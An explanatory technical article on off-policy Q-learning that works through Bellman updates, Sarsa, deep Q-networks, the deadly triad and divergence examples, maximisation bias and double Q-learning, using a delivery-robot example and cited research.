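# Off-policy Q-learning and the errors in its value estimates for unfamiliar actions

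## What is Q-learning, and what makes it off-policy?

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to make a series of decisions. The program (the agent) starts in some state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Its task is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning, one of the field's basic methods, in a 1989 doctoral thesis. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) gave a detailed proof that the method finds the best behaviour under certain conditions.

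A Q-learning agent estimates how much reward each action will lead to, acts, and then adjusts the estimate slightly based on what happened. It never builds a model of how its world works. It can also learn from records of an older version of itself, a different program or a person, which is why people apply the method to large stores of old data. But the agent picks actions with high estimates, and its estimate for an action that rarely appears in the data may be far off.

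### Values, and the equation they obey

Suppose a delivery robot starts at a junction. If it turns right, it earns a reward of 4 and its trip ends. If it turns left, it earns 1 and reaches a corridor. From there it can go to the main dock, which earns 5, or to a side door, which earns 3. Either choice ends the trip. The junction and the corridor are the states, and each has two actions.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. "Turn left, then go to the dock" is a policy, and so is "turn left, then toss a coin". To compare policies, we add up their rewards, usually discounting those that arrive later. A reward that comes $k$ steps later is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 5 one step away is worth 4.5 now.

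The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from taking that action and then following a given policy. Turning left at the junction has a Q-value of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 if the robot's policy in the corridor is to go on to the dock, but only 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 if its policy is to go on to the side door. Turning right has a Q-value of 4 in either case, so turning left is better only if the robot will go on to the dock.

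The Q-values of the best possible policy, written $Q^*$, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action, $r$ the reward that follows, $s'$ the next state and $a'$ any action available in that next state. $\max_{a'}$ is the largest value among those actions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over whatever is random in the reward and the next state. The value of an action is thus, on average, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Although $Q^*$ appears on both sides of the equation, Watkins and Dayan point out that the optimal values are well defined and unique, even where several policies tie for best. An agent needs only these values to act optimally, since it can take the action with the highest value in each state.

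Someone who knows the rewards and where the robot's actions lead can solve the equation by working backward. The dock is worth 5, so turning left is worth 5.5, which is more than 4. Q-learning is for an agent that does not know the rewards or where its actions lead.

### One update, worked through

The Q-learning agent starts with a table of guesses, one for each pair of state and action. After each step it changes one entry:

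$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

$Q$ without the star is the current estimate, and the arrow means "replace with". The expression $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the target, and the whole bracket is the difference between the target and the old estimate. The step size $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves toward the target.

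Suppose the robot's estimates for the corridor are right (5 for the dock, 3 for the side door), but its estimate for turning left at the junction is 2. The step size is 0.1. The robot turns left and earns 1. The best value in the corridor is 5, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The gap between the target and the estimate is 3.5, so the estimate rises by a tenth of that, 0.35, to 2.35. Each further visit closes a tenth of the remaining gap, and after 22 visits in total the estimate is about 5.16.

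In a world this predictable, the robot could set its estimate equal to the target in one step. Small steps are useful when the same action brings a reward of 1 on one day and 7 on another, because the estimate then has to settle on an average.

The robot had not yet gone to the dock on this trip, so it took the 5 from its own table. Using one's own estimate of the next state's value as part of the training target is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn from a single step without waiting for the trip to end, but it also means that an error in the corridor row passes into the junction row.

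### Sarsa, and the difference between on-policy and off-policy

An agent that always took the greedy action, the one with the highest estimated value, would never find out about the others, so most agents explore. A common rule is ε-greedy, where the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the greedy one.

Sarsa, which Rummery and Niranjan proposed in 1994, differs from Q-learning in how it treats this exploration. In place of the best next value, its target uses the value of the next action that the agent actually takes:

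$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

Sarsa stands for state, action, reward, state, action, the five things its update uses. Suppose the robot turns left as before, then explores by heading for the side door, which is worth 3. The Sarsa target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, and the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × 1.7 = 2.17. Q-learning would have moved the estimate to 2.35 after the same trip.

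If the robot goes to the side door on one trip in ten, the Sarsa estimate for turning left settles around 5.32, which is the correct value for a robot that continues to do so. The Q-learning estimate settles at 5.5, the correct value for a robot that never goes to the side door. Sarsa is an on-policy method because it learns the value of the policy that is collecting the data, including its exploratory actions. Q-learning is off-policy because it learns about the greedy policy from data collected by another policy, called the behaviour policy.

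Q-learning can learn from actions chosen by any policy because, once the state and action are fixed, the reward and next state depend only on the world. A record of the form (state, action, reward, next state), known as a transition, is therefore good evidence about turning left whether the robot turned out of calculation, by accident or because somebody pushed it. The $\max$ then uses the table's values to estimate the rewards from the next state onward.

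Methods that learn from the total reward of whole episodes are much harder to use with data from another policy. They have to weight each episode by the ratio of its probability under the policy of interest to its probability under the behaviour policy, and that ratio is a product over all the steps. If at each step the policy of interest always takes an action that the behaviour policy takes half the time, a matching episode of ten steps gets a weight of 1,024, so a few rare episodes determine the average.

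The cliff-walking exercise, a standard teaching example, shows how Q-learning and Sarsa behave differently. An agent has to cross a grid from a start square to a goal square, and the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, while stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. There is no discounting, and ε is 0.1. Q-learning learns the correct values for the shortest path, but the agent sometimes falls off because it still makes random moves. Sarsa learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid and collects more reward during training.

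Sarsa's detour earns more reward as long as the agent keeps making random moves. With four possible moves and one random move in ten, an agent on the edge steps off by accident one time in forty, so it loses an average of 2.5 points for every step it spends there. The detour loses a few points in total. But if the agent will stop making random moves after training, the edge path is the better one to learn. When ε shrinks gradually to zero, both methods end up on the edge path.

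A closely related method, Expected Sarsa, averages the next state's action values over the policy's action probabilities instead of using only the value of the action taken next. The robot above would therefore get a target of 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3) = 5.32 on every trip. The average can use the probabilities of any policy, including one that did not collect the data. If that policy is the greedy one, Expected Sarsa is exactly Q-learning.

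### From a table to a neural network

Watkins and Dayan proved their result for a table, on the condition that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The guarantees are weaker without a table. A table works for a robot that needs only four entries, but it is impractical for an agent that looks at a screen, because the agent will hardly ever see exactly the same screen twice.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network, called a deep Q-network, or DQN. The network's input was the last four frames of an Atari game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and it had one output for each legal action, between 4 and 18 of them depending on the game. One pass through the network gave the Q-value of every action in the current state, so finding the maximum was trivial. With the same design and settings for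 every game, DQN beat all earlier learning methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. Much of the later work kept the same basic design.

A learned function that estimates Q-values, such as this network, is a critic. Training it means adjusting its weights $\theta$ to shrink the squared gap between estimate and target:

$$\left(\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta) \,\right)^2$$

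where $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the weights. Changing the weights to fit one transition also shifts the estimates for other states and actions. That is the point of using a network, because what it learns from one screen carries over to similar screens. It also means that the critic outputs a number for every action in every state, including those with no data behind them.

Two devices go with the network. One is the replay buffer, a store of past transitions. The DQN agent kept its most recent one million frames in the buffer and trained on batches of 32 transitions drawn at random. Mnih and colleagues give several reasons for this. Each transition can be used in many updates, and random draws break up the repetition of nearly identical consecutive frames. The buffer also damps a feedback loop between the agent's actions and its training data. If the greedy action is currently "left",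 fresh data come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen. When the greedy action changes to "right", the data shift too, and learning can oscillate or diverge. The buffer reduces this effect by averaging over many past versions of the agent. Those versions had different weights and acted differently, so learning from the buffer has to be off-policy, which Mnih and colleagues give as their reason for choosing Q-learning.

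The idea of reusing experience is older than deep learning. Watkins and Dayan noted in 1992 that an agent able to remember its episodes could use each of them more than once, but that this would bias its estimates towards the particular sample it saw. With endless reuse, the agent would learn the best actions for that sample rather than for the environment that produced it.

The other device is the target network, the older copy $\theta^-$ in the formula. Without it, the targets would change with the weights being trained, whereas in ordinary supervised learning the right answers stay fixed. Suppose an update raises the robot's estimate for the junction by 0.35 and, because the network treats the two places as similar, also raises the corridor estimate by 0.3. The target has then risen by 0.27 before the next update begins. Computing targets from a delayed copy keeps them fixed until the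 copy is updated. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a copy that changes once every thousand rounds.

### Why continuous actions need an actor

DQN finds the greedy action by comparing a few outputs, one per action. A robot arm with seven joints has ten million possible actions even if each joint has only ten settings, and real joints move continuously. Searching all the possible actions for a maximum at every update is infeasible.

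The usual answer is to train a separate network, the actor, to output actions that the critic rates highly. In the generic version that Levine and colleagues describe, training alternates between the two networks. The critic's update resembles Expected Sarsa. Its target is the reward plus the discounted value of the actions that the current actor would take in the next state. The critic therefore estimates the values of the actor's current policy, whereas Q-learning aims to estimate those of the best policy directly. To update the actor, the algorithm takes states from the replay buffer but ignores the actions stored with them. It samples new actions from the actor for those states, scores each with the critic, and makes the actor more likely to choose those that score above its own average.

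This alternation reaches the optimal policy if it is repeated often enough, with a table in place of the networks and every possible transition in the buffer. In practice, with networks and an incomplete buffer, the only check on a proposed action is the critic's estimate of its value, and the buffer may contain no example of that action in that state.

### Off-policy, offline, and slightly old data

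Levine and colleagues use "off-policy" as an umbrella term for all methods that can learn from actions chosen by a policy other than the current one. Most of these methods, including DQN, still collect new data during training. DQN stored its data in a sliding-window buffer. *The Least Restriction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the usual practice, in which old transitions drop out of the buffer as new ones come in. The data in such a buffer therefore come from fairly recent versions of the current policy.

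Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset, with no new interaction during training. The behaviour policy may be unknown, and the learned policy interacts with the environment only after training has finished. Levine and colleagues describe both offline reinforcement learning and ordinary Q-learning with one general algorithm, in which the number of new transitions collected per round is adjustable. If that number is zero and the buffer is filled beforehand, Q-learning becomes an offline method, though not necessarily a good one. Offline reinforcement learning is sometimes called "batch" reinforcement learning, but *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) avoids the word because it can also mean learning in rounds with fresh data in each.

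Reusing slightly old data doesn't make an on-policy method off-policy, because the update still treats the data as if it came from the current policy. A strict on-policy method, as *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes it, needs fresh data from the latest policy for every update. If several updates use the same batch of data, the later ones rely on data from a policy that is a few steps out of date. This does little harm while the policy has barely changed, but *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that on-policy methods generally become biased when they use a replay buffer without special care.

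The delivery robot shows how large that bias can get. Suppose we have a long log from an older robot that went to the side door nine times out of ten after turning left. Sarsa, run on this log, would value turning left at 1 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 3) = 3.88. Turning right is worth 4, so the new robot would turn right. Q-learning, run on the same log, values turning left at 5.5, so the new robot turns left towards the dock and follows a better policy than the one that produced the log.

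An off-policy agent needs fewer new trials of its own because it can also learn from other data. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists earlier trials, parallel copies of the agent and demonstrations by human experts as possible sources. In some fields, new trials are hardly an option. Levine and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where nobody would test a partly trained policy on patients, but hospitals have records of what physicians did and how the patients fared.

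However, the log had to contain some trips to the dock. If the older robot had never gone there, the table entry for the dock would still hold its initial number. If that number were 20, Q-learning would estimate the value of turning left as 19, and more training on the same log would not correct the estimate.

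## When do the learned values converge, and when do they diverge?

The convergence guarantee for tables does not extend to neural networks, or even to much simpler functions. With either, the value estimates can grow without limit even when every reward is zero.

### Convergence with a table

Watkins and Dayan's theorem covers a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes it uses for each table entry, $\alpha_1, \alpha_2$ and so on, must also shrink at the right rate:

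$$\sum_n \alpha_n = \infty, \qquad \sum_n \alpha_n^2 < \infty$$

The estimates then converge to $Q^*$ with probability 1.

The steps add up to infinity, so an entry can move as far as it needs to, however wrong its initial value. Their squares have a finite sum, so the noise from random rewards and transitions eventually averages out. A step size of $1/n$ on the $n$th visit meets both conditions. Steps of $1/n^2$ add up to only about 1.64, so an entry may stop moving before the values it depends on have settled. A constant step size fails the second condition, because its squares add up to infinity. For constant steps, *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (Chen and Maguluri, 2026) gives a bound on the average squared error that falls quickly at first, but only to a floor proportional to the step size.

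To see why the estimates approach the right values at all, suppose that two tables differ by at most 10 in any entry. The highest value in any given state then also differs by at most 10 between them. Now replace every entry in both tables with its expected target. The rewards are the same for both, and the rest is multiplied by $\gamma = 0.9$, so the new tables differ by at most 9. If $T$ stands for this replacement, then

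$$(TQ)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\right], \qquad \max_{s,a} |TQ_1 - TQ_2| \le \gamma \max_{s,a} |Q_1 - Q_2|$$

An operation like this, which always shrinks distances by a fixed factor, is called a contraction. Since $T$ leaves $Q^*$ unchanged, each round of replacements multiplies a table's largest error by $\gamma$ or less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, 22 rounds cut that error to a tenth or less, while at $\gamma = 0.99$ the same reduction can take about 230 rounds.

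The behaviour policy does not appear anywhere in $T$. But Q-learning updates one entry at a time, and the behaviour policy decides which. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, write the average update of an entry, before multiplying by the step size, as

$$d(s,a)\left[\,(TQ)(s,a) - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

where $d(s,a)$ is the share of the data that comes from action $a$ in state $s$. A larger share makes the entry move faster. It does not change where the entry comes to rest, which is where the bracket equals zero. In this form, a full average update multiplies the largest error by at most $1 - (1-\gamma)\,d_{\min}$, where $d_{\min}$ is the share of the rarest pair. If that pair makes up 1% of the data and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the factor is 0.999, so learning is slow but still converges.

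If the state-action pair never occurs, the factor is 1 and convergence is no longer guaranteed. The delivery robot had this problem because its log contained no trips to the dock. The final values are independent of the behaviour policy only if every pair keeps occurring.

The theorem's conditions also differ from common practice. Liu and colleagues note that the early proofs rely on step sizes that depend on a separate count of visits to each entry, and that practitioners rarely use such step sizes. Their own proof doesn't need the counts, but it requires the behaviour policy to be a smoothed version of ε-greedy.

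### The deadly triad

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, use the term "deadly triad" for the combination of function approximation (computing values from shared weights, as a neural network does), bootstrapping and off-policy data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates how this combination can make the learned values diverge, using an example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy with only two states and one weight.

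A simple example has two states. Each has a single action, which leads to state 2, and every reward is 0, so the true values are 0. The estimate for each state is a weight $w$ times a fixed number called a feature, which is 1 for state 1 and 2 for state 2. The estimates are therefore $w$ and $2w$, and both are correct when $w = 0$. The discount factor is 0.99. Each update changes $w$ by the step size times the feature times the target minus the estimate, $\text{step size} \times \text{feature} \times (\text{target} - \text{estimate})$.

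Suppose $w$ is 1 and the step size is 0.1. A transition from state 1 has an estimate of 1 and a target of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so the update raises $w$ by 0.098. The target also depends on $w$, so it rises to 2.17, and the gap between the target and the estimate widens from 0.98 to 1.08. With $w$ at 1, a transition from state 2 has an estimate of 2 and a target of 1.98, so it lowers $w$ by only 0.1 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.004.

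If 99% of the data come from state 1, the expected change in $w$ is

$$\alpha\,(0.99 \times 0.98 - 0.01 \times 0.04)\,w \approx 0.97\,\alpha\,w$$

Each update therefore multiplies $w$ by $1 + 0.97\alpha$ on average. With a step size of 0.1, $w$ grows about a hundredfold in 50 updates, and a smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

If the proportions are swapped, so that 99% of the data come from state 2, the expected change becomes $\alpha\,(0.01 \times 0.98 - 0.99 \times 0.04)\,w \approx -0.03\,\alpha\,w$. The weight then shrinks toward the correct value of 0, halving about every 230 updates. It diverges when more than about 4% of the data come from state 1, so even an equal mix diverges.

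An agent that collected its own data here would pass through state 1 at most once and then stay in state 2, which is well within the range of proportions where the values converge. Data that come mostly from state 1 are off-policy in the sense that no agent following the policy would visit the states in those proportions. Divergence here also requires the other two parts of the triad, function approximation and bootstrapping. With a separate table entry for each state, the entry for state 2 would fall to 0 and the entry for state 1 would follow it. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual sum of rewards, which is 0. The maximum has no effect, because there is only one action.

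Q-learning can diverge even when the approximator is able to represent the true values, as a 1995 counterexample by Leemon Baird shows. The example has seven states and two actions. One action always leads to state 7, and the other leads to one of the remaining six states at random. All rewards are 0, and the behaviour policy chooses the first action only one time in seven. There are 14 weights for 14 state-action pairs, and Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022) point out in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* that these weights can represent any table of values exactly. Q-learning still diverges when the discount factor is large enough, because the pairs share weights.

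Convergence also depends on the behaviour policy. Meyn (2023), in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism*, added a reward of 10 in state 7 and used an ε-greedy agent, where ε is the share of moves made at random. When half the moves were random, the estimates converged at a discount factor of 0.95 but diverged at 0.99. With a small enough ε, they also converged at 0.99.

### How often deep Q-networks diverged

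DQN combines all three parts of the triad, yet it learned to play Atari games. In 2018, van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often variants of DQN diverge. They trained 336 configurations on each of 57 games, with three runs per game and about 20 million frames per run. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in absolute value. They counted a run as "soft divergence" if its estimates exceeded this bound.

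The estimates did not become unbounded in any run, but they exceeded 100 in 61% of the runs with basic Q-learning, which had no target network. They often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. Similarly, if the approximator in the two-state example has a second adjustable weight, the estimates seem to diverge at first but then converge to 0.

Weakening the bootstrapping made runs much less likely to go past the limit. Of the Q-learning runs that bootstrapped after one step, 94% did, compared with 21% of those whose target added up ten steps of actual rewards first. Making the data more off-policy, through replay that strongly favoured transitions with large errors, raised the share from 52% to 77%. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to be more stable because they would behave more like tables, but the share rose from 53% for small networks to 67% for larger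 ones.

Variants with a target network were the most stable. One of them, double Q-learning, also corrects for overestimation, and its estimates passed the limit of 100 in about 10% of runs. Overestimation may also have pushed some of the 61% of runs past the limit, so that figure doesn't measure the effect of the deadly triad alone. Runs with unrealistic values usually played worse, but some played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, probably because the estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order.

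In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) analyzed when a deep Q-network's update is still, to a first approximation, a contraction. They used the result to design an algorithm that trained stably on simulated robots without a target network and performed close to or above the best methods of the time.

### Changing the targets or the approximator

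A target network slows divergence but does not always prevent it. In the two-state example, suppose the target copy stays at $w = 1$ until the main weight fits its targets as closely as possible. Both states have a target of 1.98. With 99% of the data from state 1, the best fit is a weight of about 1.94, which gives estimates of 1.94 and 3.88. The target copy is then updated to this weight, and the next fit nearly doubles it again.

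The targets were slightly more accurate than the old estimates, with a largest error of 1.98 instead of 2. The fit then raised the largest error to 3.88, because state 2 supplies only 1% of the data and a large error there adds little to the average. The Bellman update shrinks the largest error, while fitting minimises an average error, so the two combined need not be a contraction. Chen and colleagues see this mismatch as the fundamental reason for divergence.

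Chen and colleagues' remedy is a cap on the value estimates, which they call truncation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no true value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the algorithm reduces any next-state estimate above that limit to the limit before using it in a target. They prove that Q-learning with a target network, truncation and a linear approximator (a weighted sum of features) is stable, assuming that the behaviour policy gives every action some probability in every state and keeps returning to all the states. Halving the sampling error takes roughly four times as many samples. The remaining error is at most the approximator's own error multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$, a multiplier of 100 at a discount factor of 0.99.

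That remainder can be large. If we apply the method to the two-state example and start from $w = 1$, the weight climbs to about 97 and stays there, although the correct value is 0. The estimates no longer diverge, but they are useless. But truncation led to estimates whose greedy policy was optimal in an example that Chen and colleagues tested, where a target network alone diverges.

*Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) combines a target network with ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights. It proves that several algorithms with linear approximators converge, including versions of Q-learning whose behaviour policy changes during training. However, the estimates converge to the solution of the penalised problem. Chen and colleagues object that the penalty in effect lowers the discount factor, so the method misses $Q^*$ even when the values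 are stored in a table. For example, a single state that gives a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. A penalty of 0.01 times the squared estimate lowers the answer to 50, much as if the discount factor were 0.98.

Another option is to restrict the approximator so that it can never enlarge the largest error, for example by having it take averages. If both states in the two-state example share one estimate $w$, the target is always $0.99w$, and $w$ shrinks to 0 whatever the mix of data. Wang (2026), in *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation*, builds on this older idea and proves convergence from a single long run of a behaviour policy that explores sufficiently. The sampling error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data. The method applies, for example, to a neural network in which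 only the output layer still learns. However, the restriction may exclude functions that would fit $Q^*$ better, and more data cannot remove the resulting error.

### Gradient methods

Ordinary Q-learning moves the estimate toward the target without accounting for how changing the weights also moves the target. Gradient temporal-difference methods account for both effects. In the two-state example, the gap for state 1 is $0.98w$, so reducing its square requires moving $w$ toward zero. With 99% of the data from state 1 and a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies $w$ by about 0.905, so the estimates converge, even though ordinary updates diverge on the same data.

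This is harder when the next state is random, because the exact gradient contains a product of two averages over possible next states, and one observed transition does not give an unbiased estimate of that product. Gradient methods therefore train a second function to estimate the average gap. Convergence proofs exist for such methods, even with neural networks. But for Greedy-GQ, a gradient version of Q-learning, Chen and colleagues note that the proof only guarantees convergence to a point where the gradient is zero and does not bound how far the estimates are from $Q^*$. A small gap doesn't guarantee accurate values either. For example, an estimate of 100 for state 2 is 1 away from its target of 99, although the true value is 0.

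These methods have also tended to learn slowly in practice. *Gradient Iterated Temporal-Difference Learning* (Vincent, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2026) tries to speed them up by training a chain of Q-functions at once. Each function learns to match the targets computed from the one before it, and also to make its own targets easier for the next one to match. The method converged on Baird's counterexample, where ordinary updates diverged.

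Vincent and colleagues tested a version of the method with a chain of five learned functions on ten Atari games. It scored 20% higher than DQN, measured by the area under the learning curve, while an earlier gradient method scored about 30% lower than DQN. The advantage shrank to 5% when they started from a stronger version of DQN. It was largest on fixed datasets, where adding the method to conservative Q-learning, an offline algorithm, doubled the score. These results are evidence about learning speed on particular benchmarks and do not prove that the learned values are accurate.

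### Unmodified Q-learning with a linear approximator

Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, gave conditions under which the original algorithm converges with a linear approximator and a fixed behaviour policy. Roughly, whatever the current weights are, the average squared size of the features must be more than $2\gamma^2$ times as large for the actions in the data as for the greedy actions. (The condition as first published lacked the factor of 2, which they later added.) If all actions have features of the same size, the condition can hold only for discount factors $\gamma$ below about 0.71, and Melo and colleagues say it will seldom hold in practice. They interpret it to mean that when the distant future matters a lot, data from one policy are a safe guide only to greedy policies close to it.

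For a long time researchers did not know whether the original algorithm could avoid divergence under milder conditions. Meyn proved in 2023 that it can, if the agent collects its own data with a smoothed, nearly greedy policy based on its current estimates. The weights then stay bounded, and there is at least one set of weights at which the average update is zero. It remained unknown whether the algorithm converges to such a set. Liu and colleagues showed how fast the average squared size of the weights falls to within a fixed bound, without adding a target network, replay buffer or penalty to the algorithm.

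A bound on the weights is weak evidence that the agent has learned a good policy. Liu and colleagues also cite a proof that finding the optimal policy can be NP-hard even when a linear approximator can represent $Q^*$ exactly. No efficient general method is known for NP-hard problems.

At a discount factor of 0.99, Meyn's theorem requires ε to be below about 0.0001, which allows fewer than about one random action in 10,000. This limit is probably stricter than necessary, since the weights stayed bounded for 1,500 updates with ε at 0.1 when Liu and colleagues tested a version of Baird's example. But both proofs require a behaviour policy that changes with the estimates, so that the agent keeps collecting data on the actions whose values it uses in its targets. Offline learning uses a fixed dataset, so neither result applies to it.

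## Why does taking the maximum of uncertain estimates overstate values?

Even when Q-learning's estimates converge or stay bounded, they tend to be too high during training. Every target uses the maximum of several estimates, and the action with the highest estimate is often one whose error is positive. Researchers call the resulting excess maximisation bias. It affects even actions that appear many times in the data. Actions missing from the data have larger errors, which also have another cause.

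### The maximum of noisy estimates

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is 0.56 on average. With ten such actions, the largest estimate is 1.54 on average.

The general argument is short. Let $a^*$ be the action that is truly best, and let $\hat{Q}$ be estimates that are each right on average. The maximum is never lower than the estimate for $a^*$, so

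$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \hat{Q}(a)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{Q}(a^*)\right] = \max_a Q(a)$$

The two sides are equal only if $a^*$ always has the highest estimate, so the excess is small when one action is clearly better than the rest. In the delivery robot's corridor, the dock is worth 5 and the side door is worth 3. With standard normal errors, the higher estimate averages 5.05. If the side door were also worth 5, the higher estimate would average 5.56.

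Thrun and Schwartz analysed the problem in 1993. They considered a state with $m$ actions whose errors are spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and showed that the average excess in the target is at most

$$\gamma\,\epsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

With $\epsilon = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 0.33 for two actions and 0.81 for ten. The excess reaches this bound when all the actions have the same true value.

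van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, added a lower bound that holds for errors of any kind, independent or not. Suppose all $m$ actions are worth $V$, the errors add up to zero, and the average squared error is $C$. Then

$$\max_a \hat{Q}(a) \ge V + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

Since the errors add up to zero, some must be positive, and these stay smallest when they are spread evenly over as many actions as possible. With ten actions and $C = 1$, the smallest possible excess is 1/3, when nine estimates are 1/3 too high and the tenth is 3 too low. The bound falls as the number of actions grows because such lopsided cases become possible, but the typical excess rises.

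Random rewards are one source of error, but overestimation also occurs without any randomness. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted polynomials to exact values for ten actions with identical true values, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring points for each action. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial fitted the given points perfectly but had larger errors between them, which increased the overestimation.

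With a table and suitably shrinking step sizes, the noise eventually averages out and the estimates still converge to $Q^*$. But some error always remains in a neural network, so the overestimation may not disappear.

### How bootstrapping compounds the excess

Suppose each maximum adds an excess of $b = 0.1$, and let $e$ be the current error in the Q-values. The maximum in the next state then has an error of $e + b$, which the target discounts, so after a round of updates the error is

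$$e \leftarrow \gamma\,(e + b)$$

Starting from 0 with a discount factor of 0.99, the error is 0.099 after one round, 0.197 after two and about 6.3 after a hundred. It settles at

$$e = \frac{\gamma\, b}{1-\gamma} = \frac{0.99 \times 0.1}{0.01} = 9.9$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the overestimate would settle at only 0.9. The calculation simplifies by assuming the same excess in every state and round. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) derive a general version in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*. They show that if estimates never match their targets exactly, the critic learns the expected discounted sum of future rewards plus the discounted sum of future mismatches.

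### When the excess changes the policy

If every estimate is 9.9 too high, the greedy action in each state does not change. DQN slightly overestimated its values in the Atari game Pong and still played optimally.

The policy gets worse when some actions are overestimated more than others. Suppose the robot's corridor has no dock, only ten side doors that are each worth 3. Turning left is now worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so the robot should turn right for 4. But if its estimates for the doors have standard normal errors, the highest estimate averages 4.54, and the estimate for turning left settles around 1 + 0.9 × 4.54 = 5.09. The trip ends after a right turn, so no later maximum inflates that estimate, and the robot turns left. In general, the bias favours actions that lead to states with many similar options or unusually noisy estimates.

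Some exploration methods also raise values on purpose, by adding a bonus to actions the agent knows little about. Maximisation bias is a poor substitute for this bonus because, as van Hasselt and colleagues point out, it appears only after an update, when the agent has seemingly learned what the action is worth.

### Double Q-learning

In ordinary Q-learning, the same table selects the best next action and supplies its value. An error that makes an action look best therefore also enters the target. Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010, separates the two steps. It keeps two tables, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and updates one of them, chosen at random, after each transition. If it is the turn of $Q_1$, the target is

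$$r + \gamma\, Q_2\!\left(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')\right)$$

where $\arg\max$ means the action with the highest value. The first table selects the action and the second evaluates it. When $Q_2$ is due for an update, the roles are reversed.

Suppose two next actions are both worth 0. The first table estimates them at 0.8 and −0.3, and the second at −0.5 and 0.4. Ordinary Q-learning with the first table would use 0.8 in the target. Double Q-learning also selects the first action but uses the second table's estimate of its value, −0.5. In other cases the second table's error will be positive, and if the two tables' errors are independent, the second table's errors average out to zero.

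But when the actions differ in value, the estimate is too low on average. In the original corridor, with standard normal errors in both tables, the first table wrongly selects the side door about 8% of the time. The second table's value for the selected action averages 0.92 × 5 + 0.08 × 3 = 4.84, which is 0.16 too low, whereas the ordinary maximum was 0.05 too high. Each table also learns from only half the transitions, which makes its estimates noisier.

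### Double DQN

A deep Q-network already has two sets of weights, the current ones $\theta$ and the target network's older copy $\theta^-$. Double DQN uses the current network to select the next action and the target network to evaluate it:

$$r + \gamma\, Q\!\left(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\, \theta^-\right)$$

This requires no extra network, but the two sets of weights are far from independent. Immediately after each copy, they are identical, so the target is the same as in DQN.

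Van Hasselt and colleagues tested Double DQN on 49 Atari games, training on each game for 200 million frames with settings tuned for DQN. To measure the bias, they compared the average value estimate with the discounted reward that the trained agent collected. DQN overestimated in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its estimates grew so large that they were plotted on a logarithmic scale, and its scores fell when the overestimation began. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the true values, and its training was more stable.

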